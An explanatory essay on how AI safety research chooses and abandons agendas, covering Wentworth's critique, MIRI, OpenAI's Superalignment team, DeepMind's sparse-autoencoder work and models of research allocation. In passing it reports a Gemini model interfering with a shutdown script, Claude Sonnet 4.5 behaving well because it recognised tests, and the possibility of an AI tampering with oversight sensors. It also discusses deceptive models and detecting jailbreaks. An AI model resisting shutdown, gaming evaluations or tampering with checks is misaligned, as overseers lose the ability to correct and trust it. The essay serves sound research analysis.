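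Wentworth's other explanation is that researchers flinch from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to deal with this without trusting the sensors, has no idea where to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies her choice, for example by saying that her work will help align an early AI that can then solve the harder problem.

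Wentworth blames much of this on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks attract fairly typical science students. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. He says such people tend to see immediately how to start on the hard problems.

### How good is the evidence?

Alice, Bob and Carol illustrate Wentworth's claim but aren't evidence for it. He says he takes the claim as given, and links to other writing for the arguments, including a review of alignment proposals by Soares. Soares thinks most of those proposals neglect what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. Someone who expects roughly continuous progress, as Shah and colleagues do, may reject this view of the hard problem and so classify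 quite different work as easy.

Some support comes from *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment. They say that very little research is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligence. But they are neutral about whether this is bad, and they aren't confident about where to draw the line. Researchers may have good reasons to approach the problem indirectly, such as preparing to automate the later work.

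Wentworth's view would be weaker if methods developed on weak models kept working on much stronger ones, because easy problems would then be a better guide to hard ones than he expects. His selection story would also be weaker if people on hard problems gave up no more often than others. Wentworth gives no figures on this, but researchers with opposing views could test it by rating each new project's importance before it begins, then checking three years later which projects still have staff and money.

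Funders sometimes support work on hard problems that doesn't produce quick results. Dewey, for example, wanted MIRI's work to continue despite his doubts about it. A few exceptions are compatible with Wentworth's claim, which is about the large majority, but they show that funders care about more than tangible output.

The flinching explanation is harder to test. Wentworth says that researchers who flinch will always find another justification if someone argues them out of the first. If every defence of a project counts as a rationalisation, nothing researchers say about their work can be evidence against his explanation. Some of the justifications he lists may also be correct.

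Later reviewers of the post disagreed about it. One critic said Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of people in the MATS training programme, and that the field was growing and included many theoretical approaches. The same critic argued that much of what Wentworth calls looking under the streetlight is sensible prioritisation, because researchers should consider whether they can make progress as well as how much it would matter. In many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so it may be unfair to expect better of alignment. The critic accepted that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

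A more favourable reader found the accounts of flinching and recruitment insightful but questioned whether researchers must face the central problem directly. Someone with good judgement might contribute more by following her curiosity and trying to understand how AI systems work.

The lost keys illustrate the argument about prioritisation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the keys are in the park, where the drunk would have a 2% chance of finding them, and a 10% chance that they are under the streetlight, where he would have a 90% chance. Searching the park would succeed 1.8% of the time and searching under the streetlight 9% of the time, so he should search under the streetlight. But if he knows that he dropped them in the park, as in Wentworth's version, he has no chance of finding them under the streetlight.

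The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely easier research is to help with the decisive problems. Wentworth thinks it very unlikely, but his post gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds. He does give a good reason not to treat an agenda's popularity as evidence that it is right, since selection would make easy agendas popular whether or not they were right. The same caution applies to his remedy, because physicists may also prefer problems they already have the tools for.

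### The case for a specific plan

The benefits that cause lock-in can still make it worthwhile to concentrate on one agenda. In the model with theorists and experimenters, suppose ten of each join and the points measure real progress. If they split evenly, the total value is 290 points. If all 20 work on A, half of them are on the agenda they like less, but the total is 350 because they help each other more. Even if everyone had overrated A, concentrating on it would beat the even split unless they had overrated it by more than 6 points per researcher. If A was the wrong choice, concentrating on B would be better still.

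Research accumulates more easily if people agree on what they are trying to do. If ten groups each use their own definition of deception, nobody can tell whether one group's detector would solve another group's problem. With a shared definition and shared tests, each group can start from the best existing detector. Interpretability and scalable oversight have both grown this way, with several groups working on related problems at once.

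Some improvements come only from sustained use. Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of flying them. A field that changes direction every year may never find out how good any of its methods could become.

Popularity can also be a sign of quality. If someone has worked on an agenda for many years without persuading anyone to join, the agenda may be unproductive. This is weaker evidence if newcomers never had the training or money to try it, but researchers presumably learn something from each other's results.

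A specific plan can also be shown to be wrong. Christiano had a definite expectation about how large a model debate needs, so he could discover that he was mistaken. Someone whose plan was "to improve human oversight" could have treated almost any result as progress. Bengio and colleagues named the quantities that must be small for their safety case to work, so critics know what to attack.

Vagueness can also lock a field in. One alignment researcher complained that several funders say they want "pre-paradigmatic" research, meaning work done before a field has settled on its basic assumptions. This gives researchers a reason never to settle on any. They can also dismiss every existing approach as fundamentally flawed, so they don't have to read it or work out what policies would follow from it. On this view, a field could spend years discussing its foundations because funders pay people to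 do so.

These are good arguments for specific plans, but the argument from testing has a limit. Physicists stopped using classical mechanics to describe very small objects after experiments contradicted it. Alignment researchers can't yet run comparable experiments on a superintelligence, and they disagree about how much tests on today's models reveal about later ones. A plan might therefore pass every available test and still be wrong, so researchers need to examine both the test results and the assumptions used to apply them to future systems.

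A plan can also be hard to abandon after it fails a test, and how hard depends more on how much people have built around it than on how precisely they have stated it. Suppose ten people spend two years on a precise theory of deception, using ordinary programming and statistics. If the theory fails, they can move to something else within months. A general preference for studying language models is far less precise, but the field could take many years to change if training programmes teach only that, funders expect it and most of the software is built for it.

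## What happened when safety agendas changed course?

Three well-known groups have abandoned safety plans and left enough of a record to show why. MIRI dropped a research project and, separately, stopped making research its main activity. OpenAI closed a team less than a year into a four-year project. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers stopped trying to understand everything that happens inside a neural network.

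### MIRI

MIRI has changed its main strategy every three to seven years. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, according to Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of reliable reasoning set out in its 2014 agenda.

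In 2017 MIRI shifted its main focus to a more practical project, which *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes in general terms. Companies train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI expected AI built this way to be too opaque to align, so it looked for another way to build AI that would be transparent from the start. The new method didn't have to be as fast as ordinary machine learning, but it had to work on a similarly wide range of problems. Researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

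MIRI also began keeping its results private unless somebody decided to release them for a specific reason. Soares thought that a better theory of how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones, and that half-finished ideas would be of little use to outsiders. Researchers said they could think more freely in private because they no longer had to work out where an idea might lead before exploring it. Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism.

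In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon. A year later MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) then quoted him as saying that the project, which had run for almost four years, had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but this also covered its other research and moving staff during the pandemic.

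Soares thought the project was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. No single result ended it. He named three possible causes of the slow progress: mistakes in how MIRI carried out the work, the difficulty of the subject, and flaws in the underlying theory. He didn't know which was responsible. The answer matters a great deal to anyone considering a similar project, because a better team could avoid MIRI's mistakes but could not make a false theory work. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders can't easily work out the cause, and other researchers could learn very little from the failure. Soares had not included this among the drawbacks of secrecy he listed.

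Some of MIRI's staff left, partly because their skills suited the old project better than whatever came next. Others stayed to try to rescue the old project. MIRI also kept a smaller programme of public theoretical research, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now its top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development. Bourgon cites two reasons for the pessimism. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, and a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI. The hope came from politicians and the public, who had responded to arguments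 about extinction better than MIRI expected. Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

MIRI said at first that it would continue to support technical research. But the Agent Foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. The team's members planned to continue independently. One of them, Abram Demski, still had no funding in August. He wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the discussions leading to the decision, and then looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

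Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new strategy. In a note on Bourgon's announcement, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. She also expected more impact from persuading scientists and AI companies than from new laws within three years. MIRI's research on verifying international agreements resembles part of what she wanted.

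Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, defended the earlier choices in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. He called agent foundations a clear success for its time because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. He thought a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. He also said MIRI seems fairly accurate at predicting whether a project will work. This is hard to check because MIRI did not publish a probability of success for the project it began in 2017.

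MIRI changed its plans much more than its view of the danger. A critic in the same discussion found it odd that MIRI's main argument had hardly changed when neural networks overtook the hand-coded AI that Yudkowsky once expected. Sabien replied that the argument never depended on the type of AI, because any system powerful enough to do what people want would be very hard to align. Even if he is right, the 2017 project did depend on the type of AI, because it could help only if MIRI found an alternative to gradient descent and developers adopted it.

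### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then run it at very large scale to help align more powerful systems. The plan assumed that AI could do useful alignment research before it became too dangerous to trust, and that people could tell whether the research was good. It also assumed that OpenAI would keep supplying the computing power, which would get harder as its products needed more of it.

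The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, was a stand-in for people supervising an AI cleverer than themselves. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and often came close to GPT-3.5. It did worse at predicting which answers people would prefer, the task most relevant to RLHF.

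Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received the fifth of computing power it had been promised. These accounts come mostly from one side of a dispute, but they point to an organisational failure, and nobody had shown that an automated alignment researcher was impossible.

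The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fixed amount based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its supply every year, it would have 800 by July 2026, and the 20 it had promised would be 2.5% of the total.

John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, took over alignment research at OpenAI but left for Anthropic in August 2024. OpenAI still had several safety teams in 2025, but Arb Research found no public alignment agenda there. Leike also moved to Anthropic, where Chen and colleagues have since shown that AI agents can find fixes for failures that people already know how to measure, so the first step of the Superalignment plan was at least partly feasible. It is much harder to say whether the plan could have aligned a superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI ended the project too early to find out.

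### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course for more technical reasons. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks by working out nearly everything they compute and why. If that succeeded, people could check for deception by looking inside a model instead of relying on its behaviour.

Developers can see every number in a network, but they don't know what the numbers mean. Each layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each piece of text the model processes. A single activation rarely stands for one idea, because the model represents more ideas than it has activations, so their representations have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

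A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the ideas. It is a small network that turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from them. A common version learns by reducing this quantity:

loss = reconstruction error + *λ* × sum of the latents

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few latents. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at which texts activate each latent and give it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

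Suppose a layer has two activations and the autoencoder has three latents. Latent A represents the pattern (1, 0), B represents (0, 1) and C represents (0.6, 0.8). If the layer produces (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild it exactly as 3 of A plus 4 of B, or as 5 of C. The latents add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours C. But if the autoencoder had never learned C, it would use A and B. The reconstruction would still be perfect, but a researcher checking whether the model was using idea C would get the wrong answer.

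This was a problem for the field because researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. Google DeepMind's team worked on the method for much of 2024. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when he and his colleagues were trying to improve this kind of score. They didn't know how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

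### The evidence against heavy investment

The team learned more when it tested whether autoencoders could do something useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using them to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. The standard method for this is a linear probe. Researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations on each, and find a weight for every activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

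Smith and colleagues expected a probe that used only a few latents to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples, but a few readable latents should capture the idea of harm itself. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

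The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder loses information about harmful intent.

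The autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, such as closing brackets. A probe could have learned those differences instead of harm. Smith and colleagues fixed this before the main comparison, so the probe benefited from what they had found with the autoencoder. They thought they could probably have found the problem without it, given more time.

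One task on one model is weak evidence about a general method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes in a wider range of difficult conditions. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets about as well as autoencoders could. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more convincing. But Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

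Other groups had found that autoencoders gave poor results on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to or subtracting from its activations. Smith and colleagues were more worried by the lack of good results than by any single bad one, because if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The team made work on autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

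A later case at Anthropic fitted the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved perfectly in the company's alignment tests, apparently because it was good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one of which described a test, and subtracted the difference while the model worked. Its rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, though some of that rise may be a side effect of subtracting activations. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, autoencoders did no better than this simple method, although people had hoped they would isolate such concepts more cleanly.

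### What Google DeepMind gave up

In December 2025 the team announced a wider change, from reverse-engineering networks to solving problems that seem important for safety, by whatever method works. It was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made on reverse-engineering, the more ambitious goal. Larger autoencoders still left part of a model's activity unexplained. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, so the experiment didn't show what the disabled part did. Newer models also reason at length and use software tools, which gives researchers much more to explain.

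Nanda had already told Wiblin in July 2025 that he no longer saw a route to understanding models deeply and reliably. His expectations had shifted from a low chance of huge success to a high chance of moderate success. For example, he thought a method that found deceptive AI fairly reliably would be valuable, provided people also used other safeguards.

The team kept much more than it gave up. It still uses autoencoders to look for things that nobody has thought to test for, such as a hidden goal or whether a model recognises the person it is being asked about. Its members' skills in working with activations and ruling out mistaken explanations are also useful for many other problems. When a Gemini model interfered with a script that would have shut it down, they found the cause and stopped the interference without interpretability tools. They read the model's reasoning, found that it was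 trying to finish the mathematics problems it had been given, and told it that allowing the shutdown was more important.

The main loss was time. Google DeepMind says significant tactical errors made its progress on autoencoders much slower than it could have been. The field may also lose fundamental discoveries, though that loss would take longer to appear. Richard Ngo objected that choosing research for its visible usefulness steers people away from such discoveries.

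### Was the outcome foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, co-author of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, responded to the announcement by calling the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety because he was sceptical of it. He blamed the field's enthusiasm for it partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, who had done much to establish this kind of research.

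Hendrycks deserves some credit for taking a position four years early, but he left interpretability off a list without forecasting how or when it would fail. If 80% of ambitious research plans fail, someone who always predicts failure will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the individual plans. To show that the failure was foreseeable, he would need to point to evidence available in 2021 that distinguished interpretability from plans that later succeeded.

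Better evidence comes from researchers who knew the work well and left before the announcement. Tan (2024) gave his reasons a year earlier in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, and cared about low-level details, such as how a network does a particular kind of arithmetic, only if they helped him understand those.

The more ambitious work may also still succeed. Google DeepMind accepts that it might with more time and investment, and does not want everyone to stop. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team has defended it in a personal capacity, partly as a way to debug models. Anthropic has continued too, and in July 2026 published a paper on a "global workspace" in language models. The term comes from a psychological theory in which separate mental processes share information by making it available to all the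 others. If models have a similar structure, people who want to monitor them may know much better where to look. That would be a good reason to keep studying how models work in general, although a model could have such a structure and still contain much that nobody can explain.

The evidence against autoencoders as a tool for known tasks is fairly strong, and much stronger than the evidence against ambitious interpretability as a whole. Smith and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

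### Bad plans or bad luck?

| Plan | How long it ran | Why it ended | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations at MIRI | 2013 to 2024, as the main focus until 2017 | Doubt that it would produce results in time | Whether it would help if researchers had decades |
| A new foundation for AI at MIRI | 2017 to 2020 | Slow progress | Whether the theory or MIRI's execution was at fault |
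| Superalignment at OpenAI | July 2023 to May 2024 | Its leaders left after disputes over resources and priorities | Whether it would have worked with the promised resources |
| Sparse autoencoders as a priority at Google DeepMind | Much of 2024, until early 2025 | Simpler methods did as well or better on useful tasks | Whether better versions will do more |

Google DeepMind's case is the most useful to other researchers because they can repeat the comparison the team published. Anyone who thinks the test was unfair can try a different task or build a better autoencoder. Outsiders can't challenge MIRI's decision in a similar way because its project was private, and only a company with enormous resources could repeat the Superalignment project.

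Changing course was also easiest at Google DeepMind, where researchers could apply their skills to a new problem on the same models the next week. MIRI had hired people for mathematics and unusual software. It then made building up a communications team a major focus, and few of the old skills were useful for persuading politicians and the public.

A research plan can fail and still have been worth trying. If Dewey was right that MIRI's theory had about a 10% chance of success, failure was always the likely outcome, so the theory's failure to help so far is poor evidence that MIRI should never have started. The same could be true of the project MIRI began in 2017, although Soares's confidence in 2018 now looks excessive. He acknowledged at the time that there was little concrete evidence of progress and that people had to judge the project mostly by abstract argument.

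Trying sparse autoencoders was also reasonable. They offered a way to find concepts in a model without knowing what to look for, and they did this well. But the team could have seen at the time that it was a mistake to spend months improving reconstruction before comparing the autoencoders with linear probes, which were already a standard method.

Superalignment's weakness was visible at the start too. Its success depended on a company in a competitive industry keeping a promise that nobody outside it could enforce. The four-year deadline was also very ambitious, but the team lost its leaders long before then.

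These cases don't show how often safety agendas fail, because they were selected for having changed course. Suppose that out of 100 agendas, 60 succeed, 30 stop without an announcement and 10 stop with one. Someone who studies only the announcements will find that every agenda failed, when the true failure rate is 40%. The plans that people abandon publicly may also differ from the rest. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for explaining his decision because "Most people pivot quietly." A fair estimate would have to start with a list compiled before anyone knew the agendas' results, such as Arb Research's review for 2025, and follow every agenda on it.

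## Should effort go to one complete plan or to many partial ones?

Researchers can't agree on how many agendas succeed because they don't agree on what success means. Suppose a new method for monitoring AI systems cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. Some researchers would call that a success, while others would say that it doesn't address the central problem and that a hundred such results might never add up to a solution.

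### The case for aiming at the central problem

In July 2022 Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals for aligning AI. He asked whether each one, if it achieved everything its supporters hoped, would deal with the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment. He had argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that figuring out how to aim a general AI at any goal is harder than choosing the goal.

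One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a very capable system pursuing even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Truthfulness is harder to define than diamond, which is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, because the definition has to cover what people believe and which ways of explaining something to them count as manipulation. Anyone who could make such a system reliably truthful would have solved a harder version of the diamond problem. MIRI had long chosen problems this way; according to *What just happened?*, Soares said in 2015 that its research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

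He had a different objection to eliciting latent knowledge, which would train one AI system to report what another knows. Suppose scientists had scanned the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learned to read what an animal was seeing. Their tools might have failed once humans invented language and began to think about abstract mathematics. In the same way, the reporting system might stop understanding the other just as the other became dangerous.

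Soares thought Drexler's separate AI services would either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He supported interpretability, but expected it to solve the central problem only if researchers understood an advanced AI well enough to redirect it. He thought they were aiming for much less than that.

Soares warned that he was arguing with imaginary versions of other researchers, and he hadn't checked most of these arguments with them. He also claimed that most of the field's working hours went to the wrong problems, but he based this on an impression rather than a count.

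Soares wanted many attempts at the central problem rather than one complete plan. He praised Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds may organise the world into similar concepts. If they do, people could recognise those concepts inside an AI. Soares expected this work to fail, but if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas of this kind, he would start to think the odds might be favourable.

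The arithmetic supports him if the agendas are unrelated. If a hundred agendas each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that any succeeds can't be more than 30%, however many agendas there are.

Wentworth added in 2025 that a partial solution has to fit into a whole solution, and that nobody has designed one. For example, one team might build a lie detector that reads a model's activations, while another builds a training method that penalises whatever the detector finds. Each might work well by itself, but together they could produce a model that has learned to lie without setting off the detector.

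Ngo criticizes safety researchers' motivation as well as their methods. Commenting on Google DeepMind's move away from ambitious interpretability in December 2025, he said that a generation of them had ended up with a "marginalist mindset". He gave the example of Newton, who could hardly have justified his work on mechanics by predicting its uses. Ngo later distinguished two groups he had treated as one. Some people no longer try to make models more aligned and work mainly on persuading politicians. Others do try, but as engineers who find fixes that work without learning anything fundamental about intelligence. Ngo accepts that engineering may reduce the risk, but he thinks this depends on luck.

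### The case for many small improvements

Rohin Shah, who led the work on Google DeepMind's five assumptions, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the approaches Ngo was criticising. He thinks that monitoring, AI control and amplified oversight could each prevent a catastrophe, although people might not know beforehand that they had done enough. Nanda doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment, but he thinks modest methods can greatly reduce the risk. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has written that he spends most of his time on fairly cheap measures that AI companies could adopt, and on how to get the companies to spend slightly more.

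Small reductions in risk can add up. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and five safety measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they reduce the risk to 11.8%. But if half of the original risk comes from a sharp left turn that would make all five measures fail, the risk falls only to 15.9%. If nine tenths of it does, the risk falls only to 19.2%.

Shah also made a more general argument. In complicated situations, he expects the chance of success to follow an S-shaped curve as people become better prepared. Extra preparation makes little difference when failure is nearly certain or success is nearly certain, and much more in between. A standard formula for such a curve is:

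chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*x*)

Here *x* measures how well prepared people are for the difficulty they face. The table shows what happens if safety research raises *x* by 0.5.

| Situation | Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could go either way (*x* = 0) | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Failure very likely (*x* = −4) | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.1 points |
| 70% chance that success is nearly certain (*x* = 6), 30% chance that failure is (*x* = −6) | 69.9% | 70.0% | 0.1 points |

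Ngo puts the chance of doom below 50%, which surprised Shah. Someone who thinks the outcome could go either way should normally expect engineering to help. The last row of the table describes an exception, where most of the uncertainty is about whether alignment is hard in the first place. Shah mentioned this possibility but thought few people would believe it.

Another exception is when people can't tell which changes are improvements. This seems closer to Ngo's position. He considers agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a neural network) about the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good. He can't tell whether RLHF, evaluations and nearly all governance work help, do harm or make no difference. Shah accepts that any sizeable part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects the field to reduce risk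 substantially overall.

A researcher who relies on many small improvements has to believe that the outcome is still open enough for small changes to matter, that the improvements won't all fail at once, and that people can usually recognise an improvement. Someone who insists on work aimed at the central problem must doubt at least one of these.

Experience doesn't settle the matter. Soares says his view does not predict much more warning before the sharp left turn than people already have, which makes it hard to test. But people can do useful work without settling it. In the example with five measures, someone might think a sharp left turn is equally likely to account for none of the risk or nine tenths of it. They should expect the measures to reduce the risk by about 4.5 percentage points, which is well worth having. They should also want somebody to work on the sharp left turn, since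 the five measures would do nothing about it.

### How to divide researchers between agendas

The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked in 1990 how a scientific community should divide itself between rival methods. If all scientists choose the method that looks most promising, the community may do worse than if some work on a method they consider less likely to succeed, because the last few people to join a crowded project usually add little.

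Suppose 100 safety researchers can work on agenda A or agenda B. If they all work on A, it has a 50% chance of success. If 70 work on A and 30 on B, A has a 45% chance and B a 20% chance. If the two chances are independent, both fail 0.55 × 0.8 = 44% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 56%. Moving 30 people to B lowers A's chance by five points, but B succeeds in a fifth of the cases where A fails, which adds 11 points to the overall chance of success.

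The gain shrinks if both agendas depend on the same assumption, for example that advanced AI will resemble today's language models. Let *s* be the chance that this assumption is true, and suppose that both agendas fail if it is false. If their overall chances are still 45% and 20%, and they are independent apart from the assumption, then:

chance that at least one succeeds = 0.45 + 0.20 − 0.09 ÷ *s*

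| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance that A or B succeeds | Compared with 100 people on A |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | 6 points better |
| 80% | 54% | 4 points better |
| 60% | 50% | No difference |
| 50% | 47% | 3 points worse |

Each agenda has the same overall chance of success in every row, but B succeeds when A has failed more often in some rows than in others. If the assumption has a 60% chance of being true, the field gains nothing from a second agenda, even though its list of projects would look more varied.

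If A and B are instead two parts of one solution and both must succeed, the chance of success is only 0.45 × 0.2 = 9%, assuming they are independent. A shared assumption helps in this case because it makes the two parts more likely to succeed together. If both depend on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both succeed rises to 15%. If a plan has ten necessary parts, each with an independent 80% chance of success, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time.

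Much of the dispute about partial work is about whether a safety measure can help without the others. Shah and his allies mostly treat safety measures as layers or alternatives, so each one helps even if others fail, while Wentworth treats partial solutions as components that depend on one another. Both kinds exist. A company can add a monitor to a system whether or not anyone has solved interpretability, but Scientist AI's guardrail is useless without a predictor that gives honest answers. A research agenda should state whether its result would be useful alone and, if not, who is working on the missing parts.

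Kitcher also pointed out that scientists may divide themselves sensibly between agendas for selfish reasons. Suppose each wants to be the person who solves the problem, and everyone working on a successful agenda is equally likely to be that person. With 100 people on A, each has a 0.5% chance. With 70 on A and 30 on B, each person on A has a 0.64% chance and each person on B has a 0.67% chance, so nobody has much reason to switch. This is almost exactly the division that helped the community.

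This works less well in AI safety because researchers get jobs and grants long before anyone knows which agenda would align a superintelligence. If they are rewarded for popular topics and quick results, ambition will lead them to choose the same agendas, as in Arthur's model of lock-in.

### How long should rival agendas continue?

In 2010 Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, modeled scientists who learn from each other's results. Each scientist uses whichever of two methods seems better and sees how well it works for herself and for the colleagues she is in touch with. If everyone sees everyone's results, a few unlucky ones can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the right method.

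Zollman's historical example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for showing it was right.

Separate teams can make a field less likely to abandon a better method. Suppose the usual method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. A team tries the new method five times and abandons it if it works fewer than three times. If the whole field relies on that one team, there is a 32% chance that it abandons the better method. If three teams each run their own five trials before comparing results, the chance that all three abandon it is about 3%.

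Zollman wanted disagreement among scientists to be temporary, since a field also has to move researchers to the better method once there is enough evidence. In his model, stubborn scientists can preserve a variety of methods even when everyone shares results, but a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected learns too slowly. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that limiting communication helps mainly when learning is difficult because there are few researchers, the experiments are small and the methods differ little.

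AI safety has some of these features, so a single bad result is a poor reason for everyone to leave an agenda. But the model also depends on experiments eventually showing which method is better. That is reasonable to expect for a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, which people can compare with simpler tools. It may not be for a method of aligning superintelligence, because the deadline could come before the decisive experiment. The field would then still benefit from having tried two methods at once, but it would learn less about which to choose.

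### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes how one company tried to plan for several possibilities. Anthropic thought that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and described what it would do in three scenarios.

| Scenario | What it means | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce everyday harms, and perhaps help governments with wider social risks |
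| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific work can prevent it | Identify the dangers, and find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Provide evidence that safety methods cannot work, and sound the alarm so that others can prevent its development |

Anthropic concentrated on the intermediate scenario, where it thought research could make the most difference, and looked for work that would also be useful in the optimistic and pessimistic ones. Methods for measuring how safe a system is, for example, could confirm that a system is safe in the optimistic scenario or help persuade governments to halt AI development in the pessimistic one. Anthropic did not give the scenarios probabilities or say how it would divide its budget between them.

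The main difficulty is knowing which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, because a deceptive model could behave well in every test. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios start with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and a model's chances of passing a hard set of tests in them are 95%, 50% and 90%. If the model passes, the probability of the optimistic scenario rises to about 40%, but that of the pessimistic scenario also rises, to about 25%.

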